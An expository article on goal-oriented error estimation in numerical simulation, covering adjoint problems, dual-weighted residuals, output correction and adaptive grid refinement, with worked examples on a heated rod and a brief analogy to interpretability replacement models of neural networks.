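# Goal-oriented error estimation: measuring the error in one chosen output of a simulation or a neural replacement model

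## Simulations, replacement models and the outputs people need from them

Goal-oriented error estimation is a part of numerical analysis that deals with the error in one chosen output of an approximate model. An engineer who simulates the air around a wing gets a pressure and a velocity at perhaps millions of points, but often wants a single number, such as the drag. Because the simulation is approximate, the computed drag has some error. Goal-oriented methods estimate that error without requiring the exact answer.

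A small error in an aeroplane's computed drag can matter more in practice than a much larger error in the air velocity far from the wing. Engineers report drag as a drag coefficient, which is the drag force divided by a reference area and by half the air density times the speed squared. A typical aeroplane at cruise has a coefficient of about 0.02 to 0.04, and the industry counts it in steps of 0.0001. On a subsonic civil transport, lowering the coefficient by one step allows about 91 kg more payload.

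Researchers who study neural networks face a similar problem when they replace parts of a network with simpler parts that a person can read. They need to know whether what they learn from the simplified network holds for the original.

### From a differential equation to a finite system

A differential equation relates a quantity to its rates of change at every point of a region. For example, suppose a thin rod of length 1 is heated evenly along its length while its two ends stay at temperature zero. In convenient units, its temperature u(x) satisfies −u″ = 1. This equation must hold at infinitely many points, but a computer can handle only finitely many conditions. The engineer therefore uses a grid to divide the rod into cells and considers only temperature profiles that have a simple shape on each cell, such as a straight line. The cells and their simple shapes are called finite elements.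 A short list of numbers, the temperatures at the grid points, now describes the whole profile.

A profile of straight pieces can never satisfy −u″ = 1, because its second derivative is zero inside each piece and does not exist at the kinks. The weak form of the equation avoids this problem. It comes from multiplying both sides by a test function v that is zero at the ends of the rod, integrating along the rod, and using integration by parts to move one derivative from u onto v. The result is ∫u′v′ dx = ∫v dx, which must hold for every test function v. This equation involves only the slopes of u and v, so u can be made of straight pieces. Each v gives one weighted average of the original equation, and requiring all these averages to hold is as strict as requiring the original equation to hold at every point.

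*On goal-oriented error estimation for elliptic problems* (Prudhomme and Oden, 1999) starts from the general problem of finding u such that B(u, v) = F(v) for every test function v. B describes the physics and F describes the loads or heat sources. The finite element solution uₕ has to satisfy this equation only for the test functions that the grid can represent, which gives one equation for each unknown.

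With a single grid point in the middle of the rod, the only unknown is the midpoint temperature, and the only equation is that 4 times this temperature equals 1/2. The approximate solution is a tent-shaped function with its peak of 1/8 at the middle. The exact solution is the parabola x(1 − x)/2, so in this toy case we can check everything that follows.

### Residuals, norms and quantities of interest

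The error is the exact solution minus the approximate solution, e = u − uₕ. In a real problem we don't know u, so we can't compute e. We can still compute the residual, which is what is left over after putting uₕ into the exact equation. In the weak form, the residual is R(v) = F(v) − B(uₕ, v).

For the rod, the residual is zero when v is the big tent over the whole rod, because that is the one equation the computer solved. For a narrower tent of height 1 that covers only the left half, F(v) is 1/4 and B(uₕ, v) is 0, so the residual is 1/4. This shows, without using the parabola, that the approximate solution fails the exact equation there. In a linear problem the error and the residual satisfy B(e, v) = R(v), which is why Prudhomme and Oden describe the residual as the source of the errors. The residual of 1/4 is an imbalance in the equation, not a temperature error of 1/4, and how much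 it affects the temperature elsewhere depends on the physics in between.

A norm measures the size of a vector or function as a single non-negative number, such as the square root of the sum of squares. The usual choice in finite element theory is the energy norm, √B(e, e), which for the rod is the square root of the integrated squared slope of the error. It is used partly because, for problems like the rod, the finite element solution is closer to the exact one in this norm than any other profile the grid allows. But Prudhomme and Oden write that the energy norm gives engineers very little relevant information when the purpose of a simulation is, say, to find the temperature or the stress at one critical point.

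That purpose is the quantity of interest, Q, which is the single number, computed from the solution, whose error matters. For a wing it might be the drag coefficient, which comes from adding up pressure and friction over the surface. Pierce and Giles treat lift and drag as integrals of this kind in *Adjoint recovery of superconvergent functionals from PDE approximations*. For a composite material it might be the average stress over the surface where two materials meet, an example from Oden and Prudhomme's *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics* (2002). In that case Q(u) = (1/|ω|) ∫ σ(u) ds, where σ is a component of the stress, the integral runs over the surface ω, and |ω| is its area. The stress at a single point needs more care, because the exact value may not be well defined there. In their 1999 paper, Oden and Prudhomme instead average over a small neighbourhood of the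 point.

The rod shows how much depends on the choice of Q. All of these figures come from the same one-point solution:

| What one asks about the rod | Exact | Approximate | Error as a share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at the midpoint | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0% |
| Average temperature | 0.083 | 0.063 | 25% |
| Temperature a quarter of the way along | 0.094 | 0.063 | 33% |

In the energy norm, the error is half the size of the solution. The midpoint value is exact because of a special property of this one-dimensional equation, and the same accuracy should not be expected in two or three dimensions. Still, the example shows that the error depends on which quantity is measured. An engineer who needs the midpoint temperature can keep this grid, but one who needs the average should add grid points.

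### When to estimate, and against what

Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity*, distinguish two kinds of error estimate by when they are made. An a priori estimate is available before the approximate solution is computed. For the rod with equal cells of width h, theory gives the error in the average temperature as h²/12, so halving the cell width cuts the error to a quarter. Such an exact figure is unusual. More often, an a priori result gives only the rate at which the error shrinks, multiplied by a constant that depends on the unknown solution. An a posteriori estimate, the kind used in goal-oriented estimation, is made from the computed solution, usually through its residual. It applies to that particular run and can also show where the grid is too coarse.

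Discretisation error comes from solving the right equations on a finite grid. Modelling error comes from solving simpler equations than the reference ones, and refining the grid does not remove it. Oden and Prudhomme give the example of glass beads in epoxy. The stiffness jumps at the surface of every bead, and resolving each jump in a large part can take too much computation, so engineers replace the mixture with a uniform material of averaged stiffness. An infinitely fine grid would then give the exact solution for the uniform material, which still differs from the solution for the mixture.

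Oden and Prudhomme measure a model's error against a more detailed model, although in principle the comparison would be with nature. Experiments have validated the detailed model, but it may take too much computation to solve. It serves as the fixed reference for models that take less computation, so the error estimate doesn't measure how well the reference itself matches reality.

Write u for the solution of the detailed model, u₀ for the exact solution of the simplified model, and u₀ₕ for what the computer produces from the simplified model on a grid. The error in the output then splits in two:

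Q(u) − Q(u₀ₕ) = [Q(u) − Q(u₀)] + [Q(u₀) − Q(u₀ₕ)]

The first bracket is modelling error and the second is discretisation error. They can cancel if they have opposite signs. If the first is +5 and the second is −4, refining the grid without improving the model increases the total error from +1 towards +5.

*Theory and methodology for estimation and control of errors* (Oden, Babuška and colleagues, 2005) uses this split and adds a third term for uncertainty in the material data. Its example is a thick block, fixed at one end and loaded at the other, with laboratory figures for aluminium that vary by 1% in stiffness (Young's modulus) and 8% in Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows as it stretches. When the properties shift by the same amount throughout the block, the worst-case error is 1.45% in the average vertical displacement of the free end and 7.27% in the average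 sideways displacement over a quarter of that end. The sideways displacement is tiny, which inflates the percentage, but anyone who needs that output still faces an error of up to 7.27%.

### From whole-solution norms to single outputs

Error estimates in the 1970s used norms of the whole solution. Babuška and Rheinboldt (1978), in *Error Estimates for Adaptive Finite Element Computations*, showed how to build an a posteriori estimate from small local calculations, with upper and lower bounds that agree up to constants independent of the grid. They used it to decide where to refine the grid, which engineers had until then decided largely from experience with similar computations. They also remarked that the same ideas might apply to errors in the formulation of a problem, by comparison with a "higher" problem. Oden and Prudhomme later did something close to this with modelling error.

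An error norm over the whole solution is a poor guide to grid refinement when drag is the only output needed. Refinement based on it can add cells where errors are large but hardly affect the drag, while a very small error near the wing's leading or trailing edge can have an enormous effect.

Work on local values such as the stress at a point began in the 1980s, and the general methods followed in the 1990s. Endtmayer and colleagues start their history of goal-oriented techniques with a survey of adaptive methods by Eriksson, Estep and colleagues (1995), *Introduction to Adaptive Methods for Differential Equations*. Becker and Rannacher published *A feed-back approach to error control in finite element methods* in 1996 and a long survey, *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*, in 2001. In the survey, they criticise global norms because in most applications these give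 no useful bound on the quantities of physical interest, and because a single global constant cannot represent how sensitive those quantities are to errors in particular places. They replace the constant with local weights computed from a second, "adjoint" problem, and they named this the dual-weighted residual method. Between the 1996 and 2001 papers, Prudhomme and Oden introduced the term "goal-oriented error estimation" along with upper and lower bounds on the output error.

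### Networks with readable parts

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes another. The numbers that pass between layers are called activations. The last layer of a language model produces logits, one raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. A gradient is the list of derivatives of one number, such as a logit, with respect to many others, such as all the activations in a layer. Standard software computes it in one backward pass through the network.

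People can rarely name what an individual activation means, so researchers look for other descriptions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to compute a layer's output from its input. A replacement model uses such parts in place of some of the original layers, and researchers can study it to see how the network might reach its answers.

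The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and their approximation, and researchers usually report its average squared size. This is a norm of the whole activation vector, much like the measures of the 1970s. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to minimise it, together with a penalty on using too many features. Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning* calls this the wrong goal, because a feature can matter a lot for the squared error but little for the network's performance.

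In simulation terms, the original network is the detailed reference model, the replacement model is the simplified one, and the difference between their outputs is the modelling error. The analogy is imperfect because the exact solution of a flow problem is unavailable, whereas anyone who has the original network can usually run both networks on the same input and subtract their outputs. An estimator for replacement models would therefore have to provide information that subtraction does not, such as how much of the output error each replaced layer caused.

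Two approximations with the same average error can differ greatly in how much error they cause in a chosen output. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the quantity of interest is 0.1 times the first plus 2 times the second. One approximation has the error (0.3, 0) and another has the error (0, 0.3), so both have an average squared error of 0.045. The first shifts the output by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the second shifts it by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is twenty times as much. A third approximation, with the error (0.3, −0.015), has a slightly larger average squared error than either, but its two errors cancel and the output is exactly right. The average error does limit the output error, since with these weights an error vector of length 0.3 can shift the output by at most about 0.6, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit a given approximation falls.

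The example gave the weights (0.1, 2), but in a simulation with a million unknowns or a network with dozens of layers, someone has to find them. That leaves the questions of how to estimate the error in a chosen output when the exact solution is unknown, and whether the method also works for replacement models, where the equations are a trained network and the output might affect safety.

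## How the adjoint problem turns a residual into an output error

In the two-activation example, the weights 0.1 and 2 converted the error in each activation into an error in the output. In a simulation the corresponding errors are unknown, so weights of this kind can't be used. The adjoint problem provides different weights, which multiply the residual, and this product can be computed because the residual can.

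### Weights for a system of linear equations

On a grid, a linear simulation becomes a system Au = f, where A is a matrix, u is the list of unknowns and f is the list of loads or heat sources. Suppose the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the unknowns, Q(u) = g·u. If there are two unknowns and only the second matters, g = (0, 1).

The adjoint problem is Aᵀz = g. Aᵀ is the transpose of A, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and z is the adjoint solution. The derivation needs only one fact about the transpose, that (Aᵀz)·w = z·(Aw) for any vector w. For an approximate solution ũ:

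| The output error Q(u) − Q(ũ) equals | because |
|---|---|
| g·(u − ũ) | Q is a weighted sum |
| (Aᵀz)·(u − ũ) | z solves the adjoint problem |
| z·A(u − ũ) | of the fact about the transpose |
| z·(f − Aũ) | u solves Au = f |

The exact solution u appears in every line except the last. There, only the residual f − Aũ and the adjoint solution remain.

Take the equations 2u₁ + u₂ = 3 and u₁ + 3u₂ = 5, with the second unknown as the quantity of interest. The exact solution is (0.8, 1.4), so the exact output is 1.4. The adjoint equations are 2z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ + 3z₂ = 1, which give z = (−0.2, 0.4). Here are three approximate solutions:

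| Approximate solution | Residual | z·residual | Exact output minus approximate output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 |
| (0.2, 1.6) | (1, 0) | −0.2 | 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 |
| (−0.2, 1.4) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.4 − 1.4 = 0 |

In the first row, a residual of one unit in the second equation makes the output 0.4 too low, so z₂ = 0.4 is the factor that converts that equation's residual into an output error. In the second row, an equally large residual in the other equation makes the output 0.2 too high. An engineer therefore has to know which equation a residual is in to estimate the output error. The sign of the result also shows whether the computed output is too high or too low, which a norm of the residual can't show.

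The third residual is the largest, yet the output is exactly right because 2 × (−0.2) and 1 × 0.4 cancel. The solution as a whole is poor, because its first unknown is −0.2 instead of 0.8. If the first unknown were the quantity of interest, the adjoint solution would be (0.6, −0.2) and the same residual would give an error of 1. Each adjoint solution applies to only one output, and a zero error in that output is no evidence about the error in any other.

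For a system this small, the adjoint saves no work, because solving Aᵀz = g takes as much effort as solving Au = f. Giles and Pierce (2001), in *Adjoint Error Correction for Integral Outputs*, point out that the adjoint saves work when g stays the same and f changes. For example, a wing designer may want to know how drag responds to dozens of changes in the wing's shape. Each change has its own f, but the same adjoint solution works for all of them. They add that this saving was the main reason many research groups were writing adjoint codes for flow simulation, and that the benefits for error analysis were "yet to be appreciated".

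In practice the adjoint solution is approximate too. If z̃ is an approximation to z, the output error becomes

Q(u) − Q(ũ) = z̃·(f − Aũ) + (z − z̃)·A(u − ũ)

Only the first term can be computed. With z̃ = (−0.1, 0.3), it would give an estimate of 0.3 for the first row of the table, and the second term is the missing 0.1. The second term multiplies the error in z by the error in u, so making both errors ten times smaller makes it about a hundred times smaller. A rough adjoint solution can therefore still give a useful estimate.

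### The adjoint as an influence function

For a differential equation in weak form, B(u, v) = F(v), the adjoint problem is to find the function z that satisfies B(v, z) = Q(v) for every test function v. If Q is linear, choosing the error e as the test function gives Q(e) = B(e, z), and B(e, z) is the residual R(z). So the output error is the residual evaluated at the adjoint solution z. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (Becker, Chouly and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula this way for soft tissue under load and interprets the adjoint part as a sensitivity factor for each place in the tissue.

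When the output is the value at a single point, the adjoint solution has a physical meaning. *A Review of Goal-Oriented Error Estimation and Adaptive Methods* (Prudhomme, 2015) uses the example of a hanging cable whose output is its deflection at one point. The adjoint solution is the shape the cable would take under a unit load at that point alone, called a Green's function. For the heated rod, it is the temperature profile that a unit heat source at the chosen point would produce.

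Suppose the output is the rod's temperature a quarter of the way along. The adjoint solution rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak of 3/16 at that point. Its value at any point is how much a unit heat source there would raise the output. A source at the quarter point raises it by 3/16, and a source at the three-quarter point raises it by only 1/16.

The adjoint solution also converts the residual found earlier, 1/4 for a narrow tent over the left half of the rod, into a temperature error. It is the sum of a tent of height 1/8 over the whole rod and a narrow tent of height 1/8 over the left half. The residual is zero for the first tent, as before, and 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32 for the second, so the predicted error is 1/32. The exact temperature at the quarter point is 3/32 and the approximate one is 2/32, so the true error is also 1/32.

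If the output is the average temperature, the adjoint solution is the parabola x(1 − x)/2, which is highest in the middle because heat added there is furthest from the cold ends. The formula gives R(z) = 1/12 − 1/16 = 1/48, again the true error. If the output is the midpoint temperature, the adjoint solution is a tent with its peak in the middle. This tent is a multiple of the one test function on the grid, so R(z) = 0. That is why the midpoint temperature was exact even though most of the profile was wrong.

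### Why the adjoint runs backwards

The 2 × 2 matrix and the rod are both symmetric. In the rod, a heat source at point A changes the temperature at point B by as much as the same source at B would change the temperature at A. Flows and processes that develop over time don't have this symmetry.

For example, a tank might lose half its pollutant every hour and receive a new amount fₖ in hour k. The amounts in the tank are u₁ = f₁, u₂ = 0.5u₁ + f₂ and u₃ = 0.5u₂ + f₃, which a computer calculates from first to last. If the output is u₃, the transposed equations are z₃ = 1, z₂ = 0.5z₃ and z₁ = 0.5z₂. The computer has to solve these from last to first, because each hour's weight zₖ depends on the next hour's weight. The weights z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so if the simulation leaves out one gram in the first hour, the final amount is 0.25 grams too low.

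In a differential equation, integration by parts has the same effect. The sign changes each time a derivative moves from u onto z. Heat conduction involves a second derivative, so the sign changes twice and the adjoint equation looks like the original. The term cu′ describes smoke carried by a steady wind of speed c. It has only one derivative, so it becomes −cz′ in the adjoint equation, as if the wind had reversed. If the wind blows from west to east past a smoke sensor, the adjoint solution is large to the west of the sensor, where a residual can affect the reading. A residual well to the east has almost no effect.

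Giles, Pierce and Süli (2004), in *Progress in adjoint error correction for integral functionals*, work through a time-dependent example using Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + ∂(u²/2)/∂x = 0, a simple model of a fluid that carries itself along. Their output is the integral of u⁴ over the region at the final time T. The adjoint equation, ∂z/∂t + u ∂z/∂x = 0, is solved backward in time from z(x, T) = 4u³(x, T), the derivative of u⁴ at time T. Because this equation contains u, solving it requires the forward solution at every time step. The approximate solution in this test satisfied the boundary conditions only approximately, so the adjoint had to weight the boundary residual too. Leaving out that term would have lost most of the gain in accuracy.

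Software can derive such backward calculations from the program itself. Giles and Pierce describe reverse-mode automatic differentiation, which breaks a program into elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, and applies their derivatives in reverse order, using values stored during the forward run. This typically takes at most about four times as much computation as the original program. The backward pass that computes gradients in a neural network is the same technique.

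### Galerkin orthogonality

For a finite element solution, solving the adjoint problem on the same grid and putting the result into the residual always gives an error estimate of zero, however large the true error is.

The finite element method chooses uₕ so that R(vₕ) = 0 for every test function vₕ on the grid, a property called Galerkin orthogonality. An adjoint solution zₕ from the same finite element space is one of these test functions, so R(zₕ) = 0. On the rod with one grid point, the approximate adjoint solution for the average temperature is a tent of height 1/8. The computed average is 25% too low, but the estimate is zero, which confirms only that the computer solved the finite element equations.

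Since R(zₕ) = 0, subtracting any zₕ on the grid from the exact adjoint solution leaves the formula unchanged:

Q(u) − Q(uₕ) = R(z) = R(z − zₕ)

Only the part of z that the grid can't represent contributes to the output error. An estimate therefore needs an adjoint solution with more detail than the grid allows, computed, for example, on a finer grid or with curved pieces instead of straight ones.

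Orthogonality also has the advantage that outputs converge faster than the solution, which is called superconvergence. R(z − zₕ) equals B(e, z − zₕ), which multiplies the error in the solution by the error in the adjoint. Both shrink as the grid becomes finer, so their product shrinks faster than either. On a rod with equal cells of width h, the energy-norm error is h/√12, while the error in the average temperature is h²/12. Giles and Pierce note that when a higher polynomial degree raises the solution's order of accuracy by one, it raises the output's by two.

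All this assumes that the solver has solved the grid equations exactly. For large problems, the solver is iterative and stops before the residual on the grid reaches zero. An adjoint solution zₕ from the same grid then becomes useful, because R(zₕ) estimates the output error caused by stopping early. Endtmayer and colleagues use this estimate to stop the solver once that error is far smaller than the error from the grid.

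### The Becker–Rannacher identity for nonlinear problems

The derivation so far used the linearity of the output to write Q(u) − Q(ũ) as Q(e), and the linearity of the equation to write the residual as B(e, v). These steps generally fail for nonlinear outputs and equations. Drag in a viscous flow, for instance, depends on equations that are nonlinear because the velocity multiplies its own derivative.

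Becker and Rannacher took their approach from optimal control, which uses a Lagrangian to combine a quantity with the equation that constrains it. For the output error the Lagrangian is

L(u, z) = Q(u) + F(z) − B(u; z)

The semicolon means that B may now be nonlinear in u, though it is still linear in z. The term F(z) − B(u; z) is the residual of u with test function z, so the Lagrangian is the output plus the residual weighted by z. If u is the exact solution, the residual is zero and L(u, z) = Q(u) for any z.

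Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian L with respect to z to zero gives the original equation. Doing the same with u gives the adjoint equation, B′(u; v, z) = Q′(u; v) for every v, where the primes denote rates of change as u moves in the direction v. The adjoint equation is linear in z even when the original equation is nonlinear. Both derivatives are zero at the exact pair (u, z), so small changes to u or z there don't change L to first order.

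An approximate pair (ũ, z̃) has two residuals. One is the usual R(v) = F(v) − B(ũ; v), often called the primal residual. The other, R*(v) = Q′(ũ; v) − B′(ũ; v, z̃), is what remains after putting the pair into the adjoint equation. If both approximations are finite element solutions from the same grid, the Becker–Rannacher identity states that

Q(u) − Q(ũ) = ½R(z − z̃) + ½R*(u − ũ) + remainder

The first term weights the primal residual by the error in the adjoint, and the second weights the adjoint residual by the error in the solution. The remainder is cubic in the two errors, so halving both makes it about eight times smaller.

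The proof follows a straight path from the approximate pair at s = 0 to the exact pair at s = 1. Let f(s) be the derivative of the Lagrangian L along this path. The total change in L is the integral of f from 0 to 1, which the trapezoidal rule approximates by ½f(0) + ½f(1). The Lagrangian is stationary at the exact pair, so f(1) = 0 and only ½f(0) remains. Since f(0) = R(z − z̃) + R*(u − ũ), this gives the two half-weighted residual terms in the identity. The error of the trapezoidal rule depends on f″, the third derivative of L along the path. Each derivative contributes one factor of the errors, so the remainder is cubic in the errors.

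For a pair that doesn't satisfy Galerkin orthogonality, the right-hand side has one more term, R(z̃). Endtmayer and colleagues give the full proof but print this term with a minus sign, although their own definition of the residual requires a plus. The linear case confirms the plus sign, because the two halves are then equal and the remainder vanishes, so the identity reduces to R(z − z̃) + R(z̃), which equals R(z), as it should.

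An equation with one unknown shows the difference between orders. Let u be the positive solution of u² = 1, with Q(u) = u. For the approximation ũ = 0.8, the residual is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The adjoint equation at ũ is 2ũz̃ = 1, so z̃ = 0.625 and the simple estimate is 0.36 × 0.625 = 0.225, while the true error is 0.2. The exact adjoint solution is z = 0.5. Adding half the residual times z − z̃ improves the estimate to 0.225 + ½ × 0.36 × (0.5 − 0.625) = 0.2025. The other correction term with a factor of one half is zero because z̃ solves the adjoint equation at ũ exactly.

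| Approximation | True error | Residual × z̃ | With the half terms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2250 | 0.2025 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1056 | 0.1003 |

Halving the error reduces the simple estimate's miss by a factor of about 4.5 and the fuller estimate's by about 9, close to the factors of 4 and 8 expected from quadratic and cubic remainders. The last column uses the exact z. Goalie's *Goal-oriented error estimation*, a manual page for mesh-adaptation software, notes that the first-order formula needs the exact adjoint solution and the second-order one also needs the exact forward solution. In practice, software substitutes better approximations for both.

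Prudhomme also obtains a nonlinear formula with no remainder by defining the adjoint with the average derivative along the path from ũ to u, instead of the derivative at ũ. In the example, the average derivative of u² between 0.8 and 1 is 1.8, and 0.36/1.8 gives the exact error, 0.2. The average depends on the unknown u, but the formula shows that the remainder in the simple estimate comes from using the derivative at ũ for the whole path.

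Most software leaves out the remainder because it should be small and can take a lot of computation. Its size depends on the problem. Prudhomme estimated the error in the horizontal velocity at one point in a flow past an obstacle. The usual estimate, the residual times the adjoint, was 1.31 times the reference error, and his separate estimate of the nonlinear terms was about 19% of that error. Including nonlinear effects lowered the ratio to 1.14.

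Refining the grid doesn't always shrink the neglected nonlinear terms relative to the output error. For a heat-conduction problem whose conductivity depends on the temperature gradient, Prudhomme can bound one of these terms only by a multiple of h², because it involves the square of the error in the gradient. With straight-line elements the output error itself usually shrinks like h², so the bound doesn't exclude the possibility that the estimate is wrong by a fixed percentage on every grid. Endtmayer and colleagues also neglect the remainder. They cite earlier work showing that it is of higher order for the Navier–Stokes equations of viscous flow, but warn that this may not be true in general.

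### Adding the estimated error back to the output

An estimate with a sign can do more than measure the error. If a computed drag coefficient is 0.0300 and the estimated error is +0.0004, then 0.0304 should be a better value. The corrected functional is this sum:

Q(ũ) + R(z̃)

The corrected output is also the Lagrangian evaluated at the approximate pair (ũ, z̃). Since the Lagrangian's first derivatives are zero at the exact pair, small errors in ũ and z̃ have only a second-order effect on it. In the u² = 1 example, the correction changes the output from 0.8 to 1.025, which reduces the size of the error from 0.2 to 0.025.

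Giles writes in *Error analysis* that he and Endre Süli recognised in 1996 how important the adjoint is for output errors, and that he and Niles Pierce developed the correction over the next few years. *Adjoint methods for PDEs*, a long 2002 survey by Giles and Süli, covers both the correction and Süli's work on error analysis and grid adaptation.

Giles and Pierce tested the correction on a one-dimensional equation like the rod's, with a load that varies along the length and a weighted average as the output. They solved both the original and the adjoint problem by finite differences, which replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid values, and drew a smooth curve through each set of results. On 16 cells, the corrected output had an error more than 200 times smaller than the uncorrected one. The uncorrected error was proportional to h² and the corrected error to h⁴, so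 doubling the number of cells divides the uncorrected error by 4 and the corrected error by 16.

With finite elements, Galerkin orthogonality would make the correction zero. Giles and Pierce avoid this by drawing smooth curves through the grid values of both solutions. The smoothed solution no longer satisfies the grid equations exactly, so weighting its residual by the adjoint gives a useful correction. On a regular two-dimensional grid, this again reduced the output error from order h² to order h⁴. Smoothing is harder on an irregular triangular grid, where Giles and colleagues had to solve another differential equation to do it. They got the same improvement but concluded that using higher-degree elements from the start would be much more efficient for this simple problem. They expect the extra step to be worthwhile in nonlinear flow problems, where the main solution takes far more work.

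The gain can be large for waves, which need a fine grid everywhere. In another test, Giles and Pierce computed a wave at the far end of a region five wavelengths long, as a simple model of radiated noise or a radar echo. They combined the adjoint correction with defect correction, which uses the residual to improve the solution before the output is computed. With both corrections, 8 grid points per wavelength gave a more accurate output than 128 points with neither. The adjoint correction alone needed about 30 points for similar accuracy. They estimated that the corrections take three to five times as much computation as the original calculation. In three dimensions, the total number of grid points grows with the cube of the number per wavelength, so going from 30 to 8 points per wavelength reduces the total by a factor of about 50.

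Once the error estimate has been used to correct the output, it no longer estimates the error that remains. The corrected value is usually better, but its error is the product term or the remainder, which the calculation hasn't measured. Giles and Pierce note that a precise estimate could serve either as a near-perfect error bound on sufficiently fine grids or as a correction, and they choose the correction. An engineer who reports the corrected drag with the original estimate as its uncertainty will usually overstate the error, but this isn't guaranteed.

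## How the estimate is computed and used to refine a simulation

The exact adjoint solution z is unknown, so software uses an approximation of z to compute the estimate. It then divides the estimate among the grid cells, splits the cells with the largest shares into smaller ones, and repeats the calculation until the estimate falls below a chosen tolerance.

### Substitutes for the exact adjoint

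Galerkin orthogonality rules out computing the adjoint in the simulation's own finite element space. The most direct alternative is to solve the adjoint problem in an enriched space, which has smaller cells or a higher polynomial degree. For the rod with one grid point and two cells, solving the adjoint problem for the average temperature on a grid of four cells gives an estimate of 1/64, while the true error is 1/48.

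In a linear problem, an enriched adjoint gives exactly the difference between the output the enriched space would produce and the output already computed. With four cells, the average temperature would have been 5/64 instead of 4/64, so the estimate is 1/64. This estimate leaves out the error that would remain with four cells. An engineer who only wants the total could get the same number by running the simulation on the finer grid and subtracting. But the adjoint also shows which cells caused the error, and the adjoint problem is linear even when the simulation is not.

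Enrichment takes a lot of computation. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of unknowns by about four in two dimensions and eight in three, so the estimate can take more work than the simulation. For this reason, Govoeyi and Richter (2026), in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*, advise against solving on a finer grid.

With reconstruction, the software solves the adjoint problem on the original grid and then draws a smoother function through the grid values, such as one parabola across two neighbouring cells. Becker and colleagues describe this as a little less accurate than solving the enriched problem but requiring much less computation. Endtmayer and colleagues derive extra terms that measure how much error the reconstruction adds, so the software can determine during a run whether to solve the enriched problem.

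On the rod, the better substitute depends on the output:

| Output | True error | Estimate with the adjoint from four cells | Estimate with the adjoint from a parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 1/48 | 1/64 | 1/48 |
| Temperature a quarter of the way along | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/48 |

The exact adjoint for the average temperature is a parabola, so the reconstruction happens to be exact. The adjoint for the quarter point has a kink at that point, which the four-cell grid can represent but the reconstructed parabola smooths out. Both outputs also have the same coarse adjoint on the one-point grid, a tent of height 1/8, so no reconstruction from it could distinguish them.

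Roth, Schröder and Wick trained a neural network to approximate the adjoint for a finite element simulation. The network is not a finite element function from the simulation's grid, so Galerkin orthogonality does not force the error estimate to zero. Govoeyi and Richter criticize this combination because it keeps the inflexible grid and adds the poor accuracy of network solutions.

### The effectivity index

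Researchers judge an estimator by its effectivity index, which is the estimated error divided by the true error. An index of 1 means that the estimate equals the true error, and an index of 0.5 means that it is half the true error. For the average temperature of the rod, the four-cell adjoint has an index of 0.75 and the parabola has an index of 1. For the quarter point, the indices are 1 and 0.67, respectively.

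Calculating the index requires the true output, so researchers test the estimator on problems with a known solution or run a reference simulation on a much finer grid. They then rely on the estimator in problems where neither exists. The reference must be far more accurate than the solution under test. In one run by Endtmayer and colleagues, the index was close to 1 on two of the middle grids but fell to 0.04 on the finest. They suspect that the reference value was no longer accurate enough, in which case the low index doesn't show that the estimator failed.

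### Splitting the estimate among cells

To decide where to refine, the software has to split the estimate R(z − zₕ) into local shares. One way is to use a partition of unity, a set of functions χᵢ that add up to 1 at every point. The tents centred on the grid points, with half-tents at the ends of the rod, have this property. Multiplying z − zₕ by each of them in turn leaves the total unchanged:

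R(z − zₕ) = Σᵢ R((z − zₕ)χᵢ)

The software divides each grid point's share equally among the cells that touch the point. For the average temperature of the rod, the two end points have shares of 1/192 each and the midpoint has 2/192. Each half of the rod therefore receives 1/96, and the total is 1/48, as it should be.

In two or three dimensions, cutting the integrals in the weak form at the cell borders adds a weighted heat flow across those borders to each cell's share. The same flow enters the neighbouring cell's share with the opposite sign, so these flows mostly cancel in the total, but they dominate the individual shares. Govoeyi and Richter report that the sum of the shares' absolute values, divided by the estimate, then grows like 1/h, so it doubles whenever the cell width h halves. The older remedy is to integrate by parts within each cell, which leaves only the jump in the heat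 flow at each border. Endtmayer and colleagues prefer the partition of unity because integration by parts is error-prone, and possibly slow, in simulations that couple several kinds of physics.

Even well-computed shares can have opposite signs, so refining the grid can make the output worse. Suppose an engineer wants the difference between the average temperatures of the rod's left and right halves. The one-point solution underestimates both averages by 1/48, so the left half's share of +1/48 cancels the right half's share of −1/48, and the difference is exactly right. If the engineer adds a grid point in the left half only, the error there falls to 1/192, but the error in the difference changes from 0 to −1/64.

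For this reason, software generally uses the signed total to estimate the error and the absolute values of the shares to choose which cells to refine. The indicator index is the sum of those absolute values divided by the absolute value of the true error. An effectivity index of 1 with an indicator index of 20 means that the estimated total is accurate, but only because large shares cancel.

The shares show where the output error originates, which may not be where the solution is least accurate. In the smoke example, an imbalance west of the sensor can produce an error at the sensor.

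### Solve, estimate, mark and refine

The software runs the simulation on a coarse grid, solves or reconstructs the adjoint, and computes the error estimate. If the estimate is above the tolerance, the software divides the cells that contribute most to it into smaller cells and repeats these steps on the refined grid.

Dörfler marking is a common rule for choosing the cells. The software marks cells in order of the absolute size of their shares, largest first, until the marked cells account for a chosen fraction of the sum of these sizes. If five cells have shares of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 70%, it marks the first two, which account for 12 of the 16. A larger fraction requires fewer rounds but refines more cells that contribute little.

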